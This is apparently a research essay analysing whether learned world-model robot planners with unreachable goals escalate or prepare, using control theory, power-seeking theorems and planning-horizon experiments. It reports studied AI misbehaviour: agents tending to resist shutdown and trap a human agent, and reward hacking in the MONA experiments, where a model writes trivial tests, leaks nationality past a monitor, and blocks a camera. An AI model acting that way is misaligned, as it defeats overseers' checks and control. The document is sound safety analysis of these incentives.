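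The paper's stability theorem covers only targets the system can hold. For other targets, Limon and colleagues say the system goes to the closest admissible steady state, and they credit earlier work by Alvarado. Which state is closest depends on the weights the designer chose, as *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) makes explicit. An encoder network also determines which states count as close, but nobody chose its weights with the task in mind.

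*Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Bonné and colleagues, 2008) studies a controller more like an embedding-distance planner, because its cost measures the distance to the unreachable setpoint itself. The paper proves that the system converges to the best steady state whenever the controller can steer it there from its starting point. The proof assumes linear dynamics and a strictly convex cost (Rawlings, 2013, *Model Predictive Control*, lecture slides). Such a cost is shaped like a bowl, with no second dip where a search could get stuck. For moving targets, *Model Predictive Control with Infeasible Reference Trajectories* (2021) proves convergence to the best feasible path under suitable conditions at the end of each plan, but leaves general nonlinear systems to future work.

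*Transient performance of MPC for tracking without terminal constraints* (Ehmann, Köhler and Allgöwer, 2025) covers nonlinear systems with a fixed target. Its controller converges exponentially fast to the best reachable steady state if the horizon is long enough and several assumptions hold. Two of these are that there is a single best steady state and that every other steady state has a slightly better one nearby, so the controller can move gradually toward the best one without having to make things worse.

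In all these results, the system moves toward the unreachable target and settles at the nearest state it can maintain. This is good evidence that failing to reach a target does not make an optimizer escalate. But the theorems assume a fixed set of available inputs, so they cannot show what an optimizer would do if it could expand that set. For example, a chemical plant's controller can open a valve fully, but its model contains no action for installing a larger one.

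### When the model is wrong

A controller with a faulty model may settle farther from an unreachable target than it needs to. *Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target* (Shead, Muske and Rossiter, 2008) simulates a plant with two inputs, each limited to between −3 and 3, and two outputs with a target of (−10, 50). Solving the paper's equations gives about (−25, 27) as the closest outputs the plant can hold, 28 units from the target. The controller instead settles at about (−2, 12), 39 units from the target.

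The controller correctly holds the second input at its upper limit but sets the first input wrongly. Lowering the first input would help, because it raises the real plant's second output, but the controller's model predicts the opposite. The controller keeps measuring the real outputs and correcting its predictions by the average error. This only shifts the predictions up or down, so the model still predicts that lowering the first input lowers the second output.

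Shead and colleagues prove that, with one input and one output, the controller settles at the right place if and only if its model has the right sign for the input's effect. With more inputs, it may need a very accurate model. Their later paper, *Adaptive steady-state target optimization using iterative modified gradient-based methods*, proposes estimating the true slopes from past settings and adding small deliberate disturbances when those settings are not informative enough.

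An embedding-distance planner can make the same error. A new camera picture corrects the planner's starting point, but not its world model's prediction of what a movement will do. If that prediction is wrong, the arm can stop at 70 cm when it could have reached 80 cm.

The proofs of convergence rest on conditions that learned embeddings mostly break.

| The proofs assume | In an embedding-distance planner |
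|---|---|
| The controller's model matches the system | A network learned the model from recordings and makes errors |
| Linear dynamics, or a slightly better steady state always nearby | The arm may have to go around an obstacle, moving away from the goal first |
| Explicit limits on states and inputs | Usually a cap on each movement, with other limits known only from the training data |
| A cost with a single lowest point | The distance is bowl-shaped in embedding space, but not always in the positions of the arm and the objects |
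| A long enough horizon or a suitable condition on the plan's end | A short horizon and no such condition |

The conditions may nearly hold for a simple reaching movement. Assran and colleagues found that the cost around one reaching task was smooth and locally convex, which supports the idea that the arm would stretch out and stop. When walls and objects are in the way, the planner can stop far from the best position it could reach.

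Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested a planner that moves a ball between two rooms joined by a doorway. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, its embedding is close to the goal's. The planner solved only 4 of the 23 cases in which the wall blocked the straight path. In one case shown in the paper, the ball stays in the wrong room until time runs out. The distances were misleading for images of real positions as well as for predicted ones, so better prediction alone would not fix them. After the researchers trained a small network to adjust the embeddings before comparing them, the planner solved 22 of the 23 cases.

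*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) constructs a starker case, in which the planner never moves even though every prediction is exact and every short search finds its best plan. The same planner reaches the goal when given nearby waypoints along a feasible route.

The goals in both papers are attainable, so a planner that has stopped is not necessarily at the residual distance. It may be at a local minimum, where every short plan looks worse than staying put. Getting stuck this way makes the planner less effective, but also less likely to find drastic actions that require moving away from the goal first.

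The embedding-distance planner also differs from these controllers because it scores only step $H$, so it does not need to reach a state it can hold. If the predicted embeddings match, a plan in which a thrown ball passes through the photographed position at step $H$ scores as well as one in which the ball comes to rest there. The remaining distance can therefore be smaller than at the best steady state, and the movement that achieves it may be more violent.

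### Saturation and windup

Ordinary controllers do make a form of extreme effort when they run an actuator at its limit. An actuator is the part that acts on the world, such as a motor, valve or heater. It saturates when it reaches its limit and a stronger command has no further effect. If a heater at full power can warm a room only to 25 °C and someone sets the thermostat to 40 °C, the heater runs at full power indefinitely and the room stays at 25 °C.

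Some controllers also add up the error over time and increase their output as the total grows. Engineers call this integral action and use it to remove small errors that would otherwise persist. When the setpoint is unreachable, the total keeps growing even after the heater reaches full power, which is called integrator windup. Suppose the heater reaches full power when the total is 100 degree-minutes. An hour at 15 degrees below the setpoint adds another 900. If someone then lowers the setpoint to 20 degrees, the room is 5 degrees too warm and the total falls by 5 a minute. The heater stays at full power for three more hours, until the total is back to 100.

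Windup is the closest example in ordinary engineering of a machine whose commands grow the longer it fails to reach its goal. It can waste fuel, overheat equipment and delay the response to a new instruction. But the controller is still using the heater it started with, and the delay is a side effect of the arithmetic, not a means of keeping the room warm. Engineers prevent windup by freezing the accumulated error while the actuator is saturated, or by changing the setpoint. *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC* describes a family of setpoint-changing techniques that grew out of a 1988 design called a reference governor.

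The basic embedding-distance planner can saturate, but it does not wind up. If its world model has not learned that the arm's reach ends at 80 cm, the model predicts that moving another 13 cm outward will reduce the distance from 20 to 7. The planner sends that command, the arm strains against its limit, and the planner sends the command again in the next cycle. This could damage the arm or crush something caught in front of it, but no total builds up from one cycle to the next. If the camera view and the planner's other starting information are the same after a thousand failures as after one, the search problem is also the same. A new goal photograph takes effect at the next search.

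Industrial experience supports the same conclusion. A 2003 survey that Rawlings reproduces counted more than 4,500 applications of MPC in refineries, chemical plants and elsewhere, and Shead and colleagues say unachievable setpoints are common in industry. If an unattainable target were enough to produce drastic action, some of these controllers should have taken it. The evidence is limited, though, because they could adjust only the inputs that engineers had connected to them.

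### A photograph compared with a paperclip count

The argument's second premise is that the agent is indifferent to what it disturbs. A paperclip maximizer is indifferent in this way because its objective counts only paperclips. A goal photograph also shows the table, the other objects and the background, and the encoder represents them too. If the arm knocks over a glass in view, the glass no longer matches the photograph and the distance usually goes up, even if the designer wrote no rule about glasses.

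The penalty protects the glass only if it is large enough. Suppose the arm that stopped with 20 cm left can gain another centimetre by pushing past the glass. If a fallen glass adds 3 to the distance, the total rises to 22 and the planner leaves the glass alone. If it adds 0.5, the total falls to 19.5 and the planner knocks the glass over.

Sakib and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in nine simulated tasks in which an arm has to move an object. They placed the arm and the object independently, then compared the effect of putting the hand 5 cm out of place with that of putting the object just far enough from its target for the task to fail. The hand's error raised the embedding distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as the object's error did. The robot filled about half of the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance. A simple linear readout could recover the object's position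 accurately from the embedding, but the distance gave that position little weight.

This matters most when the infeasible part of the photograph is the arm's own pose. A large error in the pose then always remains, and the distance gives more weight to small reductions in that error than to the objects nearby. Sakib and colleagues did not test infeasible goals, but their results suggest that the photograph would do little to protect a small glass. In a block-pushing task with LeWorldModel, they often saw the planner park the pusher and leave the block behind.

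When no action can change the mismatch caused by the infeasible part of a goal, that part hardly affects which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the photograph shows a painting that is no longer on the wall, and the arm can neither replace it nor cover the gap. The missing painting adds roughly the same amount to every plan's distance, and adding a constant to every distance does not change which is lowest. The planner therefore arranges the cups much as it would have with the painting in place.

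Some goals are unreachable because their embeddings don't come from an image of a real scene. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) considers a network that generates the goal embedding from a command. If the command allows several outcomes, training with squared error can make the network produce the average of their embeddings, which need not be the embedding of any scene. For example, the embeddings of a cup on the left and a cup on the right might average to one that no arrangement of the table can match. The planner then cannot reduce the distance to zero, even though either outcome would have satisfied the person who gave the command.

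The penalty can also lead the arm to disturb things that people want left alone. It measures the difference from the photograph, not from how the scene would be if the arm did nothing. If someone puts a mug on the table after the photograph was taken, pushing the mug out of view may lower the distance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's bit-universe agent similarly rearranged the people's region when its goal depended on that region.

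Changes to anything outside the picture, such as the lamp behind the camera, do not affect the distance. Neither do changes to anything the encoder leaves out or an image cannot show, such as a cracked motor housing or the contents of a closed drawer. A broken cup hidden behind a box adds no more to the distance than an intact one in the same place. Premise 2 holds in full for these kinds of harm.

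It may come to hold more widely as planners improve. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) found that planning success fell substantially when similar-looking objects moved around in the scene, and that training with the same distractions did not reliably restore it. The paper addresses this by selecting the parts of the scene that matter for the task before making predictions, which makes the planner better at its task. But if the goal comparison also leaves out the rest of the scene, knocking over the glass no longer raises the distance.

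## How the planning horizon limits preparatory action

Knocking over a glass to gain a centimetre helps an agent immediately, but preparatory actions, such as fetching a tool or building a computer, leave it no better off at first, or worse off, and help only later. The argument for drastic action is mostly about preparatory actions, and its third premise is that their benefits arrive within the agent's planning horizon.

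For an embedding-distance planner, this premise comes down to a comparison between two numbers. Let $d_{\text{prep}}(H)$ be the lowest predicted distance among plans of $H$ steps that include some preparatory action, and $d_{\text{direct}}(H)$ the lowest among plans that leave it out. The planner chooses to prepare only if

$$d_{\text{prep}}(H)<d_{\text{direct}}(H)$$

The payback time is the smallest $H$ for which this holds. A planner with a shorter horizon might still pick up a tool by accident, but it will not do so as a means to its goal.

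### A key, a door and a wall

A hypothetical robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor, and its goal image shows it in cell 10. At each step it moves one cell or stays where it is. A locked door separates cells 4 and 5, and the key is behind the robot, in cell −3. The robot picks up the key by entering that cell and can then go through the door. A wall that never opens separates cells 7 and 8, so the goal is infeasible.

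Assume that the world model predicts all of this correctly, the search finds the best plan, and embedding distance equals the number of cells between the robot and cell 10. The planner scores a plan by its closest approach to cell 10. If two plans tie, it takes the one that reaches its closest point sooner.

The robot can only reach cell 4 without the key, which leaves a residual distance of 6, but with the key it can reach cell 7, which leaves 3. Fetching the key takes three steps and returning to the door takes seven more, so the robot goes through the door on the eleventh step.

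| Horizon $H$ | Lowest distance without the key | Lowest distance with the key | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Walks to the door |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | Walks to the door |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Walks to the door, which is quicker |
| 11 | 6 | 5 | Fetches the key |
| 13 or more | 6 | 3 | Fetches the key |

The payback time from cell 0 is therefore 11. In general, if the key is $b$ cells behind the robot and the door is $f$ cells ahead, the payback time is $2b+f+1$. It grows by one with each step the robot takes toward the door. When the robot is at the door, in cell 4, the key is seven cells behind it and the payback time is 15. A planner with a horizon of 12 would fetch the key if it started in cell 0, but if it started at the door, it would stay there indefinitely.

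With a long enough horizon, then, the planner gathers a resource in pursuit of a goal it can never reach, which is a small-scale version of what the classic argument predicts. But the impossibility of the goal has little to do with this behavior, since the thresholds would still be 11 and 15 without the wall. The wall only determines where the robot stops, which is cell 7. Once it is there, no horizon would give it a reason to do more, because nothing else in the corridor helps.

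The planner fetches the key even though it cannot reach the goal within its horizon, because its distance-based score improves with partial progress. Under an all-or-nothing score, every plan would score 0 whether or not it included the key, so the score would not favor fetching it.

The threshold also depends on how the designer scores the route. Scoring only the final step gives the same thresholds of 11 and 15, since the robot can wait at its closest point. If the score instead sums the distance at every step, the planner fetches the key only if its horizon is at least 23. Compared with walking to the door and waiting, the trip for the key adds 33 to the total before the robot gets any closer than it could without the key, and each later step recovers at most 3.

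A short horizon limits how many steps each preparation can take to bring the planner closer to its goal, but not how many preparations it makes. If the wall were replaced by a long series of locked doors, each with its key three cells down a side passage, the robot would need three steps to reach each key, three to return and one to go through the door. A planner with a horizon of 7 that searches again after each move would open every door, even if there were thousands. It could not collect two keys for a door that needs both if fetching the second took it past the seventh step. A planner with a short horizon can therefore keep acquiring things over a long period only if each stage brings it closer to the goal within that horizon.

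The planners of 2025 and 2026 differ on this test. V-JEPA 2-AC, with a horizon of one, and RoboJEPA, with a horizon of five, would never fetch the key. LeWorldModel, with a horizon of 25, could fetch it if its world model had learned what keys do and its random sampling included the right sequence of actions.

None of these planners looks nearly as far ahead as the AIs in stories about superintelligence. RoboJEPA's steps each last a fifth of a second, so a resource that takes a day to produce a net benefit takes 432,000 steps. One that takes a year, which would be quick for a supercomputer, takes about 158 million.

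### Power at different discount rates

Most theoretical work on foresight and instrumental convergence uses discounting instead of a fixed horizon. A discounting agent multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.5$, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value. When $\gamma$ is near 0, almost nothing beyond the next step counts, and when it is near 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones.

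In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved how optimal agents tend to behave when nobody specifies the rewards. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A state's POWER is roughly how well an optimal agent can expect to do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

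The main example is a fork where the road on the right leads to a copy of everything on the left, plus further options. When $\gamma=0$ and the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to go either way, because it compares only the two states next to it and the extra options lie farther on. V-JEPA 2-AC, with its horizon of one, is in much the same position.

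For any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, going right is best for more reward functions than going left. The proof starts with any reward function that makes the left road better and swaps the rewards of matching states on the two sides, which produces a reward function that makes the right road better. The right road also has options with no counterpart on the left, so more reward functions favor it overall. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real environments rarely contain exact copies of this kind, which limits the theorem.

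The results apply much more widely at $\gamma=1$, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future and what happens on the way no longer matters. It then tends to head for parts of the environment with more places to end up. Shutdown, a state with no exit, is only one such place. If there are twenty in total and the rewards are random, shutdown is the best for only one reward function in twenty. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

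They are more careful about agents that are very far-sighted but have $\gamma$ below 1. POWER changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so an action that leads to more POWER at $\gamma=1$ also does so at values close enough to 1. They leave it to future work to show that such actions tend to be optimal at those values. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

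Even at the limit, the choice that gives an agent more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one small example, one path keeps three final states open and the other only two. The first path has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the one state that only the first path can reach. Keeping options open can also make an agent less destructive. Turner and colleagues expect an optimal robot to tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer possible futures.

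We can learn little about a planner with a known objective by averaging over random objectives, but such averages do show how the advantage of a position depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured this by computing POWER, which is an average of this kind, for every cell of several small mazes.

In a maze of 31 cells, an agent with a discount rate of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. All junctions were about equally good because the agent cared only about the cells next to it. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. One outlying junction was at least ten steps from the far corner, while a central junction with the same number of exits was at most seven steps from any cell. Harris varied the discount rate from 0.01 to 0.99 and found the same contrast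 between short-sighted and far-sighted agents in an irregular maze of 220 cells.

Far-sighted agents may therefore compete for the same few positions. In a follow-up, *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) put two agents with unrelated goals in the maze. One stood for a human, and the other for an AI system that learned while the human's behaviour stayed fixed. When the agents could not share a cell and both had a discount rate of 0.99, the AI agent had the most POWER where it was about to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once the discount rate passed about 0.9, though Harris and Suo describe this only as an observation and don't show the data. At 0.9, the weights on all future steps add up to ten steps' worth of reward, about the distance across the maze.

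Longer foresight made the agents' interests less opposed when they could pass through each other. The correlation between their POWER across positions was −0.54 at a discount rate of 0.1 and −0.32 at 0.99. When they could block each other, it was −0.45 at both rates. The far-sighted agent gained one particular strategy whose benefit comes only after many steps. POWER measures how useful a position would be on average, so these results are evidence about incentives, not about how often an agent with a particular goal would block the corridor.

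### Discounting, a cutoff and the horizon used in training

A discount rate and a planning horizon both make an agent short-sighted, but discounting never reduces a distant benefit to zero. At $\gamma=0.9$, a benefit 100 steps away counts for about 1/38,000 of its value, so a big enough benefit would still justify giving up a little reward today. A planner with a horizon of 99 steps ignores that benefit, however big it is.

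In the corridor, an agent that minimizes the discounted sum of its distances from cell 10, with no cutoff, fetches the key if $\gamma$ is above about 0.94, because being three cells closer forever eventually outweighs the trip. If the key is one cell further back, at −4, an agent starting at cell 0 needs 13 steps instead of 11 before fetching the key leaves it closer to the goal than it would otherwise be. A planner with a horizon of 11 or 12 then never fetches the key, even if the door opens onto the goal. The discounting agent still does if what lies behind the door is good enough to justify the longer trip.

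A cutoff is therefore the firmer restraint, but it is also abrupt. The planner does not go to the key at −4 when $H=12$, but sets off for it at once when $H=13$. A planner tested at one horizon may behave differently at a slightly longer one.

The horizon used in training differs from the planning horizon. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Training usually gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, even many steps later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes giving an action credit only for its own immediate reward. To keep the system useful on long tasks, an overseer predicts how useful each action will be later and adds this approval to the reward.

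MONA is a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks need a preparatory action, an early step that brings no reward by itself but makes a later reward easy to obtain. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the current state and reward, while ordinary training also gives it an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

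They tested this in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards.

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so that poor code would pass. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on a separate set of good ones.
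- **Judging loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the basis of the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
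- **Pushing boxes.** A simulated agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. By first pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent could deliver both boxes and score twice.

The box-pushing setting is the closest to a planner because Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps the agent optimized over. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized over one step delivered one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job, but there was still a range of horizons in which it did so without blocking the camera. This is direct evidence, though from a toy world with two boxes, that a shorter horizon can remove a preparatory action, including one that disables a safeguard.

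A short training horizon gives a weaker guarantee than a short planning horizon. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't ensure that a system never carries them out, since it may have learned to pursue them in some other way. An embedding-distance planner has no learned habits of action, and its program enforces the horizon in every search.

For these planners, the length of training sequences affects only the quality of predictions. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC's world model to predict one and two steps ahead, but an engineer could still chain fifty one-step predictions together. The planner would then have a horizon of fifty steps, though errors would build up along the chain.

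MONA also failed in one version of the loan setting, where the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and measuring the result. The model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality, even though training still credited only one step at a time. A score that contains information about later outcomes restores foresight, and a learned cost-to-go can likewise give a planner foresight beyond its horizon.

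### How far ahead a short rollout can steer

Engineers keep horizons short because long ones require more computation and give prediction errors more time to accumulate, not for safety. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance. Their $K$, the number of imagined steps, is the planning horizon $H$ here, and a rollout is an imagined sequence of states.

Alrasheed and colleagues attached identical small prediction networks to five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and used Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They started from a point in a successful expert demonstration and took the frame $L$ steps later as the target. The world model then predicted the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. Each sequence's score was its closest approach to the target, as in the corridor. If the score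 is a good guide, few random sequences should beat the expert's. The researchers define the plannable range as the largest tested $L$ at which, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences beat the expert's.

With a horizon of five, the range was between five and ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks, typically about 33. On recordings of a real robot, the range was no better, at zero to five steps, though a step there covers a different length of time. The published V-JEPA 2-AC could pick out the recorded actions for a target one step ahead but was close to chance for one ten steps ahead. It had not trained on that robot, which may partly explain this.

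The researchers then changed one thing at a time, using V-JEPA 2.1.

| World model and horizon | Plannable range |
|---|---|
| Trained on five-step predictions, $H=5$ | 10 steps |
| Trained on one-step predictions, $H=5$ | 5 steps |
| Trained on twenty-step predictions, $H=5$ | 10 steps |
| Prediction network 81 times larger, $H=5$ | 10 steps |
| Trained on five-step predictions, $H=20$ | At least 20 steps |

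The larger network, with 305 million parameters instead of 3.75 million, predicted better but did not extend the range. With ten times as many sampled candidates, the planner still failed all 60 attempts on three tasks that it had always failed before.

Lengthening the rollout helped. For targets 20 steps away, 33% of random sequences scored better than the expert's at a horizon of 5, 16% at a horizon of 10, and none at 20. A short horizon could even make most random sequences look better than the expert's. When the task was to close a drawer, three quarters of them did at a horizon of 5, and none did at 20.

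A planner that planned only five steps ahead with a perfect simulator succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% when it was twenty steps away. It scored plans by the true positions of the hand, its fingers and the objects. With the learned world model, success at twenty steps was 40%, so perfect prediction over five steps added only one percentage point. This rules out poor prediction as the main cause of the drop.

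Longer rollouts also helped when the planner controlled the arm. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, extending the horizon from 5 to 20 raised success from 17% to 37%, or to 29% when the planner examined fewer candidates to keep computation equal. On all sixteen tasks, with a single image of the finished job, a horizon of 30 raised success from 30% to 47% with the same computation. Observing the scene after every step added little at the short horizon, and subgoals from an expert added the most.

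All of these goals were attainable, so the experiments don't directly test what a planner does when its goal is out of reach. They do test the payback condition's main claim, that the horizon, as well as the predictor's intelligence, limits what a planner will do. A planner with a better world model but the same horizon still doesn't count benefits that arrive after that horizon.

However, this restraint is unlikely to last. Longer horizons make robots more successful, so developers have a strong reason to extend them, and learned models can already support this. V-JEPA 2.1's predictor still ranked the expert's actions reliably thirty steps ahead, even against slightly altered versions of them. At that horizon, fetching the key in the corridor is easily worthwhile.

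### Detours and shortcuts

A distance score favors actions that bring the robot closer to the goal, but many useful actions don't, at least at first. An arm may have to move its gripper around an object before grasping it, and the robot in the corridor has to let its distance to the goal rise from 10 to 13 to get the key. If the plan ends during the detour, the score includes the added distance but not the progress that the detour makes possible.

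Distance also becomes less informative when the target lies beyond the plan. In one Meta-World task, Alrasheed and colleagues compared the best candidate's score with the average. The gap was 40% of the average when the target was at the end of a five-step rollout, and 3% when it was twenty steps away. With a gap that small, good and bad plans score almost the same, so small errors in the embedding could determine which one is chosen. A longer detour is therefore harder for the planner to favor, because the plan covers less of the benefit and the score separates the alternatives less clearly.

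The planner can also make the opposite error and find a path where none exists. *Predictive but Not Plannable* calls these errors latent shortcuts. A predicted sequence can end close to the goal in embedding space even though no real movements would take the robot there in the time available. In the corridor, suppose the world model was trained on too few examples of locked doors and predicts that the robot can walk straight through both the door and the wall. The direct plan is then predicted to reach cell 10 in ten steps, with a distance of zero. No plan that includes fetching the key can score better, so the robot never fetches it at any horizon and keeps walking into the door.

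Ordinary distance makes such errors more likely because it is the same in both directions and doesn't account for time. Moving between two states is often easy in one direction and hard or impossible in the other. For example, a robot can drop a key through a grating in one step but may never get it back.

The paper's remedy, RC-aux, trains the world model on predictions several steps long. The reachability estimate comes from a small additional network trained on recordings. If one frame follows another after eight steps, the pair counts as reachable within ten steps but not within five. Without examples labeled unreachable within the given number of steps, the network could ignore that number and learn only which frames come from the same recording.

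During planning, RC-aux multiplies the usual distance by a factor that shrinks when the goal looks reachable from some point along the plan:

$$C_{\text{RC}}=C\cdot\max\big(m,\;1-\lambda R\big)$$

Here $C$ is the ordinary cost, $R$ is the highest reachability estimate along the plan, $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts, and $m$ is a small minimum. With $\lambda=0$, this is the ordinary planner.

The researchers added RC-aux to LeWorldModel and compared it with a version given the same amount of extra training. In a task with a wall between the robot and many of its goals, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. Most of this gain came from training with RC-aux, since the retrained model reached 74.8% when it planned with ordinary distance. The improvement was much smaller on three other tasks and absent on a block-pushing task where LeWorldModel already succeeded about 91% of the time. This pattern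 fits the explanation, because shortcuts through obstacles should matter most where there are obstacles.

RC-aux makes a planner more likely to choose a detour that works, since a plan can get credit for reaching a state from which the goal is reachable. But it does not extend the planning horizon, $H$. At step $k$ of a plan, the network estimates only whether the goal is reachable in the remaining $H-k$ steps, so a plan gets no credit for picking up a key if the goal can't be reached until after step $H$.

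## How learned cost-to-go, subgoals and tree search lengthen foresight

To account for what happens after step $H$ without simulating it, a planner needs a cost-to-go, an estimate of the remaining time or cost to reach the goal from the state where the plan ends. Chess players do something similar when they calculate a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position from experience.

The effective horizon is how far ahead consequences influence the choice of action, including through a learned cost-to-go or a subgoal. It can be much longer than $H$, so a planner with a small $H$ may still act to gain distant benefits.

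### One step of lookahead can be enough

Let $D(s)$ be the length, in steps, of the quickest route from state $s$ to the goal. In every state except the goal itself,

$$D(s)=1+\min_a D(s_a)$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. This is a simple form of Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It holds because the quickest route consists of one step followed by the quickest route from wherever that step leads. A planner that knows $D$ exactly can therefore compare single steps, take the one with the lowest remaining count, and do as well as a planner that searches an unlimited future.

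In the corridor with the key and the locked door, now without the permanent wall, the robot is 3 steps from the key and the key is 13 steps from the goal, so the trip takes 16 steps. A step left, toward the key, leaves 15 steps. Staying put leaves 16, and a step right leaves 17, because the robot would have to come back. A planner that scores states by the steps remaining goes left, away from the goal, with a horizon of one. With embedding distance as its score, it would need a horizon of 11 to do the same.

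The estimate has to be accurate, though, because going left beats staying put by only one step, so errors of more than half a step could change the choice. A longer search leaves more room for error. After five steps the robot could be in cell −1 with the key, 11 steps from the goal, or waiting at the door without it, 20 steps from the goal. Each estimate could be wrong by four steps and the planner would still choose the key.

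With the wall back in place, the goal is unreachable, so $D$ is infinite in every cell, with or without the key. Since $D$ no longer ranks one state above another, the planner has no reason to fetch the key. An embedding-distance planner with a long horizon would still fetch it for the partial progress. An exact cost-to-go would therefore remove the planner's reason to prepare when the goal is infeasible.

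A learned cost-to-go probably would not. A neural network returns a finite number for any pair of images, extrapolating from its training pairs. If its training recordings predated the wall, it would still estimate 16 steps from cell 0. The robot would fetch the key, walk to cell 7 and push against the wall, while the estimate stayed at 3. If the goal looked unlike anything in the recordings, the estimates could be almost anything, and the planner would still steer toward the state with the lowest one.

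### Learning the cost from recordings

Ordinary embedding distance is a poor estimate of cost-to-go except near the goal. Sakib and colleagues took pairs of neighboring positions and checked whether the one closer to the goal in the maze also had the lower embedding distance to it. This was nearly always true right beside the goal, but six short moves away it was true 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Raw pixel distance became less useful at the same rate as distance between V-JEPA 2's embeddings, so a better encoder may not help much.

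Several groups have therefore trained a replacement. For the safety argument, it matters whether the replacement could lead a planner to prepare in a way that nobody recorded. Suppose some recordings show a robot wandering from cell 0 to cell −3 and end when it picks up the key there. Others start at cell −3 with the robot holding the key and show it going through the door to cell 10, but none shows the whole trip.

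*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could in principle join the two sets of recordings. It trains the encoder so that the distance between two embeddings is a cost-to-go. For each recorded step toward or away from a goal, training follows Bellman's equation with discounting and pulls the distance before the step toward one plus $\gamma$ times the distance after it, with $\gamma$ just below 1. Some of the training goals come from other recordings, so the count for cell −3 with the key, learned from the second set, can pass back to cell 0 in the first.

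Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are probably inaccurate far from the goal. Few training examples cover any particular distant pair, and discounting flattens the differences. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, the cost is 7.9 at 15 steps from the goal and 8.3 at 17 steps, but the costs at 50 and 52 steps differ by only 0.01. An infeasible goal has a cost of 10 from every state, which is finite but, like an infinite cost, gives the planner no basis for ranking the robot's options.

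*Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026; first titled *Temporal-Distance JEPA*) uses a simpler signal. If one frame comes seven steps after another in a recording, the network learns to estimate about seven steps from the first to the second. Its estimate for the reverse direction can differ, as it should when an action is hard to undo, such as dropping a key through a grating. In Two-Room, a simulated world with a doorway, ranking positions by this estimate gave a correlation of 0.71 with the true number of actions needed, compared with 0.28 for embedding distance.

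This training would not reliably produce the unrecorded trip. Frames from different recordings have no step count between them, so Bai and Xiong only push the estimates for such pairs above a fixed minimum. They note that some of these frames can be reached from one another. They define the true cost of an unreachable goal as infinite, but the minimum is finite, and the training has no signal for which goals are unreachable.

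*Time-to-Goal* (Yu and Ye, 2026) drops the step counts and uses only the order of events. It trains a network of 0.18 million parameters to assign a shorter distance from the starting frame to a frame soon after it than to a much later one. The encoder and world model stay unchanged. Since all three frames come from the same recording, the training also provides no direct evidence about the unrecorded trip.

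Yu and Ye's results also show how easily a score can discourage preparation. When they averaged the estimated time to the goal over the whole plan instead of its last steps, the success rate for moving a cube fell from 63% to 4%. They explain that approaching the cube and preparing to grasp it still look far from the goal, so averaging penalizes time spent on these steps. Summing the distance at every step had the same effect in the corridor.

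Longer foresight does not always improve control. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block, Bai and Xiong's planning cost ranked frames by time much better than embedding distance did. Yet planning with it succeeded only 69% of the time, compared with 86% for embedding distance on the same trained model. Most of the extra failures came after the pusher had touched the block, when fine positioning matters.

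Mylonas and Spyropoulos let the planner generate its own recordings. It begins near the goal, where embedding distance works, and a small network learns a better cost from the order of frames in successful runs. The next attempts start farther away and use that cost. This way, a preparatory step that the planner first took by luck could become part of the cost without anyone demonstrating it. But the method can't work for an infeasible goal, because it needs successful runs to learn from.

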